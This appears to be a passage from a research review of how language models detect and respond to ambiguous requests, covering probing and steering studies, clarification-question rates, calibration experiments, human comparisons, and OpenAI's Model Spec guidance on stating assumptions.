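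*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 173 questions about company accounts, each with two defensible answers. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could refer to the whole company, which made $46.75 billion in 2023, or to its Family of Apps segment, which made $62.87 billion. Two annotators with financial qualifications checked whether the questions were ambiguous, and mostly agreed that they were. But five other annotators, who saw each question with a passage from the accounts and recorded the answer they would treat as correct, reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. All five gave the same answer on 93% of the questions.

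The two groups may have differed in expertise, and a request for the correct answer implies that there is only one. But the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* received a similar instruction when they answered. The five annotators settled on a plausible reading and stopped there, which nobody would call concealment.

A model's ability to recognise ambiguity when asked doesn't show that it concealed a doubt when it answered. A reader who settles quickly on one reading, and looks for others only when told to, will also do well at judging whether requests are ambiguous and still ask few questions. To support the claim of concealment, researchers would have to detect the doubt while the model is answering, using a prompt that doesn't suggest ambiguity.

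### What probes find while a model reads a question

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They averaged each model's activations over the words of a question and trained a probe on these averages to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. On 2,000 new questions from each of two datasets, the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. A probe that used a single neuron, meaning one number in the model's internal state, was nearly as accurate for Mistral and Gemma, as was a probe that used three neurons for Llama.

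These scores are far above those for the models' stated verdicts in *Knowing but Not Showing*, but the gap may not mean that models register much more ambiguity than they report. The clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became a question about the NBA All-Star game in 2018. A probe could score well by detecting an extra name, year or country. It also reached nearly full accuracy within the first five layers, before the model has done much processing, which fits this simpler explanation.

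As a check, the team ran their smallest probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes labelled 89% to 98% of them clear. But trivia questions are often long and detailed, so they share the rewrites' telltale features. Short questions with only one reading would be a harder test.

The team then used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations as it processes a request:

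h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the pattern and α sets how strongly the researchers add it. To obtain v, they compared ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer or asked about with clear questions that it had answered. They steered the models on ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly, using 500 from each dataset. Changing one to three neurons made the models decline or ask on 12% to 52% of these questions, and changing all the neurons raised the range to 54% to 93%. Reversing the pattern in the same few neurons made models answer 17% to 56% of the ambiguous questions that they had declined to answer or asked about.

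Each of these models therefore has internal activity that can switch it between answering and holding back. But v comes from a comparison that mixes ambiguity with declining to answer, so it may capture a general reluctance to answer more than doubt about what the user means. The team tested for side effects on clear questions by checking whether the probe would mislabel them, but didn't check whether steering would make the model decline them. If steering made the model decline clear questions as often as ambiguous ones, the effect would have little to do with ambiguity. And since the experiments used only chat models, they can't show that training had suppressed the signal.

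#### Probes on base models

Wang and colleagues probed four open Qwen models. On the two larger ones, they tested whether a probe could distinguish questions with an unclear scope, as with Meta and its segment, from questions with an unclear measure, such as which definition of operating income to use. The probe was right 80% of the time, while always choosing the more common kind of ambiguity would have scored 60%. When they repeated the test on the base versions of these two models, the best probes scored 71% and 74%.

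The information was therefore present before post-training, and post-training seems to have left it at least as easy to read. If the information amounted to doubt, this would count against the erased-doubt form. But it may only reflect vocabulary, because people use different words to ask about scope and about measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to control for this.

Other results from the same study suggest that a signal a probe can detect is not necessarily a doubt that affects the model's answer. The probe detected ambiguity about when a company counts its revenue as earned more easily than any other kind, scoring 0.93 where guessing gives 0.5, yet no model ever asked about it. The benchmark has only nine such questions, so the models' failure to ask is weak evidence. Across Qwen models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the kind of ambiguity was about equally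 detectable at every size, but the larger models were much better at asking about the right thing. Wang and colleagues conclude that models represent ambiguity without acting on it. The probe may instead be detecting what a question is about, which a model can represent without doubting what the user means.

#### Directions that change a model's confidence

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tried to change a model's confidence through its representation of ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with versions rewritten to have a single meaning, then averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. This gave them a separate direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity, such as words with several senses and unclear grammar.

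They then asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how far steering moved its answer towards "yes". Steering had more effect on ambiguous sentences than on their clear versions, so it did more than make the model say yes to everything. But Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak, and one of their examples suggests that steering can produce false claims of ambiguity as well as reveal doubt that the model's answer left out. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, Llama 3.3 70B normally said there was no ambiguity. With the direction added, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the word "current" makes clear which one is meant.

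The effect on confidence was clearest after further training. On AmbigQA, the model's calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0.543. Steering lowered it to 0.458 but also made the answers somewhat less accurate. Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned the model in a way that discouraged changes outside the ambiguity directions, and the error fell to 0.090. It fell to 0.127 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.136 with fine-tuning along random directions, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning of any kind, and the ambiguity directions added a little more.

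The model was far too confident at first, so many changes that lowered its confidence would have improved its calibration. The measure also concerns whether the answer is correct, not which reading the user meant. Nikas and colleagues caution that they may not have found a representation of ambiguity itself, since they didn't separate ambiguity from difficulty or general uncertainty.

### What models ask when they have the option

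If training keeps a model from expressing doubt, explicitly inviting it to ask questions might bring that doubt out. Wang and colleagues gave models the explicit option to ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions before answering. On the financial questions, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both used this option about 99% of the time.

The content of the questions is weaker evidence of hidden doubt. The questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity, but it was the main point of only 6% of GPT-5's first questions and 4% of GPT-4o's. More often, the questions were about which period the user meant. If a model had been unsure whether the user meant Meta as a whole or its Family of Apps, its question would presumably have been about that.

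The simulated user's answers did not help much either. GPT-5 gave the intended answer to 6.4% of the questions when it could only search and 20.2% when it could also ask for clarification. GPT-4o fell from 12.1% to 4.6%, mainly because it kept asking for details after the simulated user had replied. Both models were right more than 93% of the time when the researchers supplied the intended reading. The task is also hard for people. Two annotators who could ask one question per item reached only 30% accuracy on a sample of 50 items.

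The same team also gave three OpenAI models 200 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, again with permission to ask for clarification. GPT-4o mini asked on 27% of them, GPT-4o on 2.5% and GPT-5 mini on fewer than 1%. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4o had labelled 80% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions as ambiguous, so permission to ask did almost nothing to close the gap between how often it identified ambiguity and how often it asked. Permission may have been too weak to overcome the model's training, but the result is also consistent with GPT-4o not considering a second reading until a prompt tells it to look for one.

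Further training can make a model ask for clarification, but it may not be bringing out doubt the model already had. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on example conversations containing well-aimed questions. To produce these, they had to tell a larger model which kind of ambiguity to ask about, because it otherwise asked almost only about the reporting period. Before training, the small model asked for clarification on 40% of the questions with unclear scope and 50% of those with an unclear measure. After training, it did so on all of them. Its accuracy rose from 15% to 60% where the measure was unclear but fell from 32.5% to 22.5% where the scope was unclear, because it now asked even when it could have answered correctly at once. A newly learned habit of asking would produce this pattern whether or not the model was in doubt.

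### Doubt about which object the speaker means

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured doubt about particular objects. This is closer to the case of the two Alexes than a general judgment that a request is ambiguous. In their task, a human Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI Worker how to build it. The Worker can't see the target but sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces fit that description, the Worker has to guess or ask. The researchers marked by hand which piece each Helper meant, so they could tell when the Worker chose correctly.

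They compared three measures of confidence on 554 turns in which GPT-4.1 placed a piece. One was the probability the model gave to the number of the piece as it wrote its move. Another was the same probability after a correction fitted to the model's actual accuracy. For the last, they asked the model separately to spread its belief over all the available pieces. The final column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right placement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, for which guessing would score 50%:

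| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | Placements that were right | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when making the move | 97.3% | 53.4% | 44.2 points | 64.4% |
| The same, corrected | 53.1% | 53.4% | 15.7 points | 62.3% |
| Belief stated on request | 54.7% | 53.4% | 15.2 points | 64.8% |

GPT-4.1 acted as though it were almost certain, but the confidence it reported was much lower and matched its average accuracy. Of all the studies, this result comes closest to what we would expect if a model had doubts that it left out of its answer.

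The gap may still not indicate a flaw, because the probability of an action is not the same as a belief. A listener can choose the most likely reading every time and still be unsure of it. The model may also work out its stated belief only when asked. Poelitz and colleagues treat all three measures as outputs of the model rather than direct measurements of its internal state.

The final column also shows a limit to how much doubt the model's moves can have left out. Its stated beliefs separated right placements from wrong ones hardly better than the probability of the move did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the model for its beliefs gave a more realistic overall level of confidence but little extra information about which placements were wrong. In the first two puzzles, where only 36% of placements were right, the stated beliefs did not separate right from wrong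 at all.

#### Vague instructions

Poelitz and colleagues replayed the turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, rewriting each instruction at four levels from over-detailed to vague. They measured how widely a model spread its stated belief using entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the model's belief that the Helper means piece i. Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its belief on one piece and about 3.18 if it spreads its belief evenly over 24. As instructions became vaguer, stated entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77, which is like going from an even split between about 4 pieces to one between about 16. The error rate rose from 0% to 77%. The model's stated doubt therefore rose along with its errors, but it was already high for the clearest instructions, which the model never got wrong.

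The models also placed a piece less often as the wording became vaguer, as the pragmatic account predicts. With each step towards vagueness, the share of turns on which they placed one fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 24 for the newer models. All three were also more likely to hold back when their stated belief was more spread out, so training can't have completely disconnected their behaviour from their doubt.

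#### Rival pieces

In another test, the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces. In one version of the board, every other piece looked different from the one the Helper meant, and in another, several looked similar to it. Adding similar pieces is like adding a second Alex to the user's contacts.

The error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated doubt barely changed. Entropy rose by 0.05 to 0.19 per step, about a fifth of the effect of vaguer wording. The models were generally no more likely to withhold an answer.

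When the rivals appeared, the model's favourite piece changed on 38% of turns with images of the board, and 79% of these changes were to one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance. With a written description of the board, the favourite changed on 46% of turns, and 58% of the changes were to a look-alike. With images, the model's belief in whichever piece was its favourite fell by only 7 percentage points when the favourite changed and 6 when it stayed the same. The model often moved most of its belief to a rival instead of dividing it between the right piece and its rivals. An assistant that behaved this way with a second Alex in the contacts might go from 90% sure that the user meant the colleague to 85% sure that the user meant the cousin.

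The model seems not to have formed the doubt at all. The researchers asked it directly to consider every piece, which gave it the chance to report doubt, and it still put most of its belief on one of them. This is hard to reconcile with a model that represents the right doubt but leaves it out of its answers. It doesn't fit the pragmatic account well either, since a competent listener should become less sure when several objects look much like the one described.

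Training may also have distorted the stated beliefs, in which case a probe might find doubt that the model doesn't report even when asked. The test also doesn't show why the doubt is missing. Post-training might have erased it, or the models might never have been able to tell the pieces apart. Misreading the images is part of the problem, since a written description raised accuracy from 52.9% to 66.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.4% to 71.7% for GPT-5. But rivals caused extra errors with written descriptions too. Poelitz and colleagues didn't test base models, so their study can't compare calibration before and after post-training, as studies of factual questions have done.

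#### How often the models asked

With images, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on 3.5% of the turns that contained an instruction, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models named the piece causing confusion in nearly all their questions. GPT-5 also placed its questions fairly well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the Worker in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where the Worker had been right. With written descriptions, this difference largely disappeared (29.4% against 26.5%).

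When the models did place a piece, their stated doubt poorly predicted whether they had chosen correctly. A randomly chosen wrong placement had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only 55% to 66% of the time. If the models had expressed doubt whenever their entropy was above its median, they would have flagged 57% to 68% of their wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of their correct ones.

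#### How people judged the replies

Poelitz and colleagues then asked 210 people in Britain to take the Helper's side in recorded turns from the first two puzzles. Each participant rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece and decided whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a more specific instruction. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions:

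| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original reply | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The reply with a precise description of the chosen piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The description, with doubt added on about half the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The description, with doubt added when the model's entropy was high | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original reply and a view of the Worker's board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

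With only the original reply, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The Worker often just repeated the Helper's own description, which gave no sign that the Worker had chosen a different piece. Clark's account of conversation, in which people signal understanding by carrying on, would predict this. The participants were judging recordings, and people solving their own puzzle might have checked more carefully.

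A precise description that expressed no doubt reduced the acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points. Adding doubt reduced it by about another 21, but only because the researchers already knew which moves were wrong and added doubt only to some of the wrong ones.

In the version that relied on GPT-4.1's own entropy, 29 of the 42 expressions of doubt (69%) were on wrong moves. About 64% of all moves in these puzzles were wrong, so this was little better than placing the doubt at random. Participants accepted the 13 right moves that came with doubt 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves when they saw only the description.

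## Do models commit where people commit?

If chat models commit to one reading because they infer meaning as competent listeners do, they should settle on the same readings as people and hesitate where people hesitate. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same unclear words. Some mismatch would be unsurprising, because Tang and colleagues found that models with different knowledge differ substantially in which questions are ambiguous for them. But large, regular differences between people and models would be hard to explain as pragmatic inference.

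### Which readings people and models choose

The most direct comparison comes from Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*. They collected 500 exchanges from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for questions about anything. Each exchange consists of a question, an answer and the asker's reply, which often reveals what the asker meant. For example, someone asked why the TI-84, a school calculator, is "so huge" when a phone can do much more. The answerer explained why the calculator is so popular in schools, but the asker replied that they wanted to know why it is so bulky. The sample includes many such failures by design, with 400 of the 500 replies suggesting that the answer had missed the point.

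Srikanth and colleagues then measured how much the readings varied across all the answers to each question:

1. GPT-4o and a smaller Gemma model listed possible readings of the question. After the team removed near-duplicates, about nine were left per question.
2. Another language model searched each answer for a passage that addressed each reading. One answer could match several readings.
3. Each match counted as many times as the answer had upvotes from other users.
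4. A formula called softmax turned the total v for each reading into a share, and the entropy of these shares measured how far people were from agreeing:

share of reading i = e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j)

The team put the same questions to 12 instruction-tuned models, from 2-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, and told them to answer in at most five sentences. The team then matched the answers to readings in the same way and added up the matches across the 12 models, without using upvotes. Each question therefore has one distribution of readings for people and one for the models as a group.

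Questions that divided people also tended to divide the models, with a correlation of 0.32 between the entropies of their readings. For example, both groups were spread over seven readings of "Can literature not be about humans?" The pragmatic account predicts this modest agreement. But where people converged on one reading, the models usually converged on a different one or stayed spread out. Most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about whether the asker was drinking in a way that doesn't cause intoxication, while the models wrote about the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

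Srikanth and colleagues doubt that models fully consider why someone would ask a question. But the models saw only the title of each post, while forum users could also read earlier answers and any text the asker had posted below the title. For example, someone who asked about not being able to get drunk may well have said there what they had been drinking.

The formula also overstates how much people agree. If there are only two readings and one has four more upvotes, it gets 98% of the weight, and most of the threads had only 2 to 10 comments. For "What's with all the stop signs in the US?", the human distribution puts 98% on how effective stop signs are. The models' top reading was why the US has so many compared with other countries, which many readers would find at least as natural.

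As a check, two people who saw only a question and its possible readings rated how likely each reading was. Their ratings were more evenly spread for the 50 questions with the highest entropy than for the 50 with the lowest, so entropy does reflect real differences in clarity. However, when askers explained what they had meant, their clarified questions tended to be further in meaning from the most popular reading than their original wording was. This is partly because the team chose so many exchanges that had gone wrong, but it means a model could disagree with the crowd and still be right about what the asker meant.

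### Covering many readings at once

A single answer from a model addressed 77% of the listed readings on average, compared with 44% for a single answer from a person. On 84% of the questions, the models together addressed every reading that people had addressed, and usually more. These models seem to have been less selective than people on open-ended questions, which challenges the premise that a chat model picks one reading of an unclear request and answers it.

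The percentages may be misleading because the readings probably overlap. With about nine readings per question, 77% is about seven readings in five sentences, and 44% is about four in an ordinary Reddit comment. It seems unlikely that so many comments answer four separate questions. For the question about literature, five of the seven readings ask in slightly different ways whether books can be about something other than people, so one sentence about a novel narrated by a horse might match all five.

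Srikanth and colleagues removed only 18% of the generated readings as near-duplicates. In *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a different method of grouping by meaning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's clarifications of ambiguous questions by about half, from an average of 5.37 to 2.75. The two studies used different questions, so the second result can't be used to correct the 18% figure, but it suggests that many overlapping readings may have remained in Srikanth and colleagues' set.

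Other features of the automatic matching may have favoured the models:

- GPT-4o and a Gemma model wrote the list of readings, and versions of both were among the 12 models tested. When students wrote their own readings for 30 questions, the list contained only 78% of them.
- Annotators judged that 24% of a sample of the listed readings did not reasonably follow from the question. Addressing such a reading raises a model's coverage but doesn't help the asker.
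- In a sample of matches between readings and comments, 87% were correct. A longer answer gives the matching model more chances to find a false match.

Coverage also varied little with model size, from 75% for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model to 80% for GPT-4o mini. If coverage measured skill at noticing alternative readings, the difference would probably be larger. The scores may be similar because the models wrote answers of similar length.

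The five-sentence limit could have affected the results in both directions. The team imposed it to make models choose their most likely readings instead of hedging. Chat models often write more than five sentences, so they might cover even more readings in normal use. But a forum user can post a single line, so part of the gap between models and people may come from length. A forum user can also leave other readings to other commenters, while a chat model is the only one answering. The models probably did cover more readings than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

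An answer can also cover several readings without telling the user that the question was unclear. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that this broad coverage may come from training on how satisfied people are with an answer. Raters' preferences could have this effect, since Singhal and colleagues, cited in *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), found that annotators often favour long, catch-all answers to underspecified questions. Preference training might then discourage clarifying questions without encouraging commitment to one reading, because a broad answer also gives raters a complete response to approve.

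Saparina and Lapata point out that answers covering every reading tend to be wordy, and that some readings contradict each other or can't share one response, as with database queries that need different tables. Covering every reading is even less useful for actions. An assistant that sent a confidential draft to both Alexes would cover both readings but also disclose the draft to the wrong person, the mistake the user most wanted to avoid. Silent commitment is therefore likely to be more of a problem when a model has to act or give a short answer than when it has room to explain.

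### When models hedge or ask

Ellinger and Groh studied a case where a short answer is natural. A conversation mentions several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" Only one of the things mentioned fitted the question in 52 conversations, while two fitted it in another 227. They tested DeepSeek v3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B in five languages.

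When two things fitted the request, the models still answered without hedging or asking 78% of the time on average. That figure includes answers covering both the helicopter and the owl, which the scoring counts as correct. GPT-4o mini got less than 13% of these items right, so it nearly always committed to one of the two. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave a plain answer only 30% of the time in English and otherwise mostly hedged, for example by saying what would be true if the user meant the owl. Across all five languages, it hedged on 35% of the items and asked for clarification on 5%.

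Qwen3-32B also hedged often, on 41% of the items with two candidates. It gave plain answers on 70% of the items with one candidate, compared with 41% to 49% of those with two in English, French, Russian and Chinese. The pragmatic account predicts more plain answers when there is only one candidate, but a competent listener would rarely need to hedge when only the helicopter could fly.

An added instruction to respond in simple language was enough to make the models less cautious. Plain answers rose to 97% on average for items with two candidates. The instruction doesn't help determine whether "it" means the owl or the helicopter. "Do you mean the owl or the helicopter?" would also suit a user who wants simple language and perhaps a short reply. So a model may commit because of the style the user asked for, even when its evidence about the meaning is unchanged.

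Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 1,388 pairs of replies, all from conversations about flying. On items with two candidates and different topics, the model's rate of correct replies rose from 13% to 96%. After training, it asked for clarification 60% of the time and hedged 36%. This supports the earlier evidence that preference training can encourage questions as well as discourage them. But the comparison used only unclear items, so it cannot show whether the model learned when to ask or just learned to ask more.

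The study compared models with a standard its researchers set, not with people, who may fall short of it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 typed conversations in which one person, the Architect, told another, the Builder, how to construct something in Minecraft. The Builders asked 182 clarifying questions but hardly ever about ambiguous references, and the paper reports only one question near a phrase with more than one possible referent.

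Many of these phrases were harmless. When an Architect said "that's perfect", it didn't matter what "that" was. Others caused trouble, as when one Builder acted on "the previous one" without asking, chose the wrong block and had to correct the mistake. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two things the Architect meant. The Builders preferred to ask about the overall plan, with questions such as "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?", or to build something and then ask "like that?" The models never asked the second kind of question.

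The models asked more than people did about ambiguous words and less about the task, so they were not always more willing to commit. People may have asked less about the words because moving a block in Minecraft takes little effort, so they could act and wait for a correction. The models seem to have responded more to how the instruction was worded than to what was likely to go wrong.

### Adapting to the speaker

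A listener can also learn from experience whether to trust a guess. *When Contextual Inference Fails*, the block-building study with Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 learn this way. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. For example, after asking for a stack of three green blocks, the speaker might ask for "a yellow stack" beside it. The natural reading is three yellow blocks. This kind of guess was always right with Pia but wrong for 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the models saw what the speaker had wanted.

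The models rated their certainty from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's were 0.3 lower and Claude's only 0.1 lower. Certainty about complete instructions stayed high with both speakers, so the lower ratings for Lisa were specific to her incomplete instructions. GPT-5.1 adapted much as people did. Gemini's certainty stayed somewhat low when Pia took over from Lisa, a pattern few people showed.

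In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction instead of rating their certainty. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the chance of guessing correctly is p, then:

expected points from guessing = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points from asking and then building correctly = 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better when p is below 75%. The natural reading was right every time with Pia and a third of the time with Lisa, so a model that had learned this should never have asked Pia and should have asked Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions. The table shows the average number of questions each model asked:

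| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, once the speakers are known | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 behaved ideally with Pia and badly with Lisa, and Gemini did the reverse. Neither changed its behaviour much from one speaker to the other. The published total of 168 questions implies only four sessions per model. Claude's small difference could easily be chance, but the contrast between GPT-5.1 and Gemini is too large to be chance.

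GPT-5.1's results look most like concealed doubt. Its certainty ratings fell more than the other models' did when Lisa was speaking, yet it never asked her anything. But the ratings came from separate sessions, and asking for a rating may itself have led the model to consider how reliable Lisa was. Gemini's results do not fit a general reluctance to ask. Each model seems to have followed a fixed policy on incomplete instructions, regardless of the speaker.

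People differed widely in their willingness to ask. Half of the participants never asked a question. The other half asked questions about 27.5% of Pia's instructions and 37.1% of Lisa's, rightly questioning the unreliable speaker more often. These rates aren't directly comparable with the models' because the participants lost no points for asking and received no answers.

The models could identify Pia as easier to follow, but they wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. Both speakers had left out the same amount. A model with that explanation would have no reason to stop questioning Pia when she left something out.

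Other evidence on context is mixed. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, models given relevant passages asked fewer clarifying questions, and the drop was sensibly larger for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. But in the puzzle study described earlier, adding similar-looking pieces to the board barely changed how often recent GPT models declined to commit.

### Responding to the cost of a question

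A competent listener should also ask fewer questions when the penalty for asking rises. There is a hint of this in the block-building study. In a pilot with no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Once each question lost 5 points, GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini still asked nearly every time. Testing only one penalty can't show whether a model responds to the size of the penalty or just to the mention of one.

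In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) varied the penalty for asking a question. They tested six open vision-language models, which process both images and text. Each model saw frames from simulations in which a robot arm had failed at a task, and could either choose a repair itself or first ask a simulated person what had gone wrong. The penalty was 1 unit for a correct repair and 11 for a wrong one, because the robot had to undo a wrong repair and start again. The simulated person gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time.

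The models diagnosed failed grasps correctly only about 32% of the time. From this and the costs, Pathak and Krishna could calculate the best choice at each price:

| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of a correct diagnosis is below | Best choice at 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Ask |
| 3 | 59% | Ask |
| 6 | 24% | Act |
| 10 | Never ask | Act |

No model's rate of asking followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every price. InternVL3's rate fell only from 97% to 77%, when it should have fallen to zero. Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the price was low. Cosmos-Reason2's rate ranged from 11% to 89% depending on how the prompt described the decision, but did not change with the price as it should have.

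These results are a poor guide to how leading chat models handle unclear requests. The models had only 7 to 16 billion parameters, and Pathak and Krishna name frontier systems as the obvious next ones to test. The tasks also involved doubt about the physical cause of a failure, not about what a user meant. The models' confidence ratings were useless. On grasp failures, Qwen's rating was always 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2's was always 100. Moving "cannot be determined" from last place to first in the list of options nearly eliminated that answer in several cases. Models this sensitive to layout, with such uninformative confidence ratings, are unlikely to weigh the consequences of a wrong answer.

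A text-only study suggests the problem isn't confined to small vision models. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let models answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert for a fee. A correct answer was worth 1 point and a wrong one 0. At the highest fee, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, so consulting was always a mistake. All seven models studied in detail still consulted the expert, between 21% and 94% of the time.

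Adding a small fee of 0.1 points made four of the seven models consult the expert more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. All seven sought help more often on questions where their measured confidence was lower, so they were using their doubt, but they had trouble combining it with the fee. In a separate test with stated probabilities and costs, they read the cost correctly at least 97% of the time but chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. When You and colleagues gave them the expected score of each option, they chose correctly 83% to nearly 100% of the time.

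This over-asking is the opposite of silent commitment, and may be partly due to how the task presents the choice. The prompt offers consulting an expert as one of two options, while a user who writes "Send Alex the draft" doesn't mention that the model could ask a question. A model could therefore ask too often when a prompt offers the option and too rarely when it doesn't, without properly weighing the downsides in either case.

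You and colleagues also ran a simpler version with 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest fee, 16 models clearly sought help more than half the time, but for 18 others the evidence did not establish a rate above 5%. Insensitivity to cost is common, but it varies too much between models to predict a particular chat model's behavior from the robot study. These experiments varied only the price of help, not the harm done by a wrong answer.

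## Could answering first be a deliberate design choice?

In the block-building study, GPT-5.1 almost never asked a question and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always did, whichever speaker gave the instructions. Fixed habits like these could come from a developer's decision. A developer might conclude that a quick attempt usually serves people better than a question, and train or prompt its models to answer first. The model would then settle on the colleague whether it was 95% or 60% sure.

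The case for such a default is that a wrong answer in chat often wastes only the time it takes to read, and the user can reply "No, the other Alex". A clarifying question delays the answer and annoys users who think their meaning was obvious. An attempt can also help people work out what they want. Someone looking for a present for Alex may not think to mention a budget until the model suggests an expensive watch.

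But a mistake is cheap only if the user notices it and can easily put it right. The simple rule for when to ask can be extended to include this:

expected cost of answering first = p × [n × c + (1 − n) × L]

Here p is the chance the model has picked the wrong reading, n is the chance the user notices, c is the effort of correcting a mistake the user has noticed, and L is the loss from a mistake nobody catches. Answering first makes sense while the total is less than the burden of asking a question.

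Suppose a user has two drafts and asks for a summary of "the draft" before a meeting. The model has a 30% chance of picking the wrong one. A question would take half a minute, correcting a noticed mistake takes one minute, and preparing from the wrong summary wastes an hour. These invented figures give:

| Chance that the user notices | Expected cost of answering first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
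| 100% | 0.3 minutes | Answer |
| 99% | 0.5 minutes | Answer, just |
| 95% | 1.2 minutes | Ask |
| 50% | 9.2 minutes | Ask |

Answering first is the better default here only if the user catches about 99 mistakes in 100. People may fall far short of that, since participants in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues accepted 78% of wrong moves when they saw only the original reply. A misreading can be especially hard to spot because every sentence in the summary may be true of the other draft.

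Stating the assumption, as in "Here is a summary of Tuesday's draft", makes a misreading easier to catch and takes almost no time to read. The argument that users can easily correct a wrong answer therefore supports answering with a stated assumption much better than answering without one.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI publishes its policy in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". Its guidance on unclear requests has changed. The first version, from May 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The February 2025 version included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The newer wording lets the model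 state its guess and go ahead without asking.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask where appropriate.

OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to thezvi's summary of the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example about comparing job offers, in which the model may rely on priorities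 the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

OpenAI doesn't want the model to announce every assumption, though. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group that came up in earlier conversations. The model should use the names of the group's three restaurants without asking which company the user means. OpenAI wants the kind of inference that the pragmatic account describes here, because the common ground leaves little doubt about which company it is.

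In another pair of examples, a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. According to Clubic, the model should check before ordering if the user then asks for a chocolate lava cake, but it should order cupcakes for their child's class without asking. To follow this policy, a model has to infer why the user wants the cakes, because counting the possible meanings of a phrase wouldn't distinguish the two requests.

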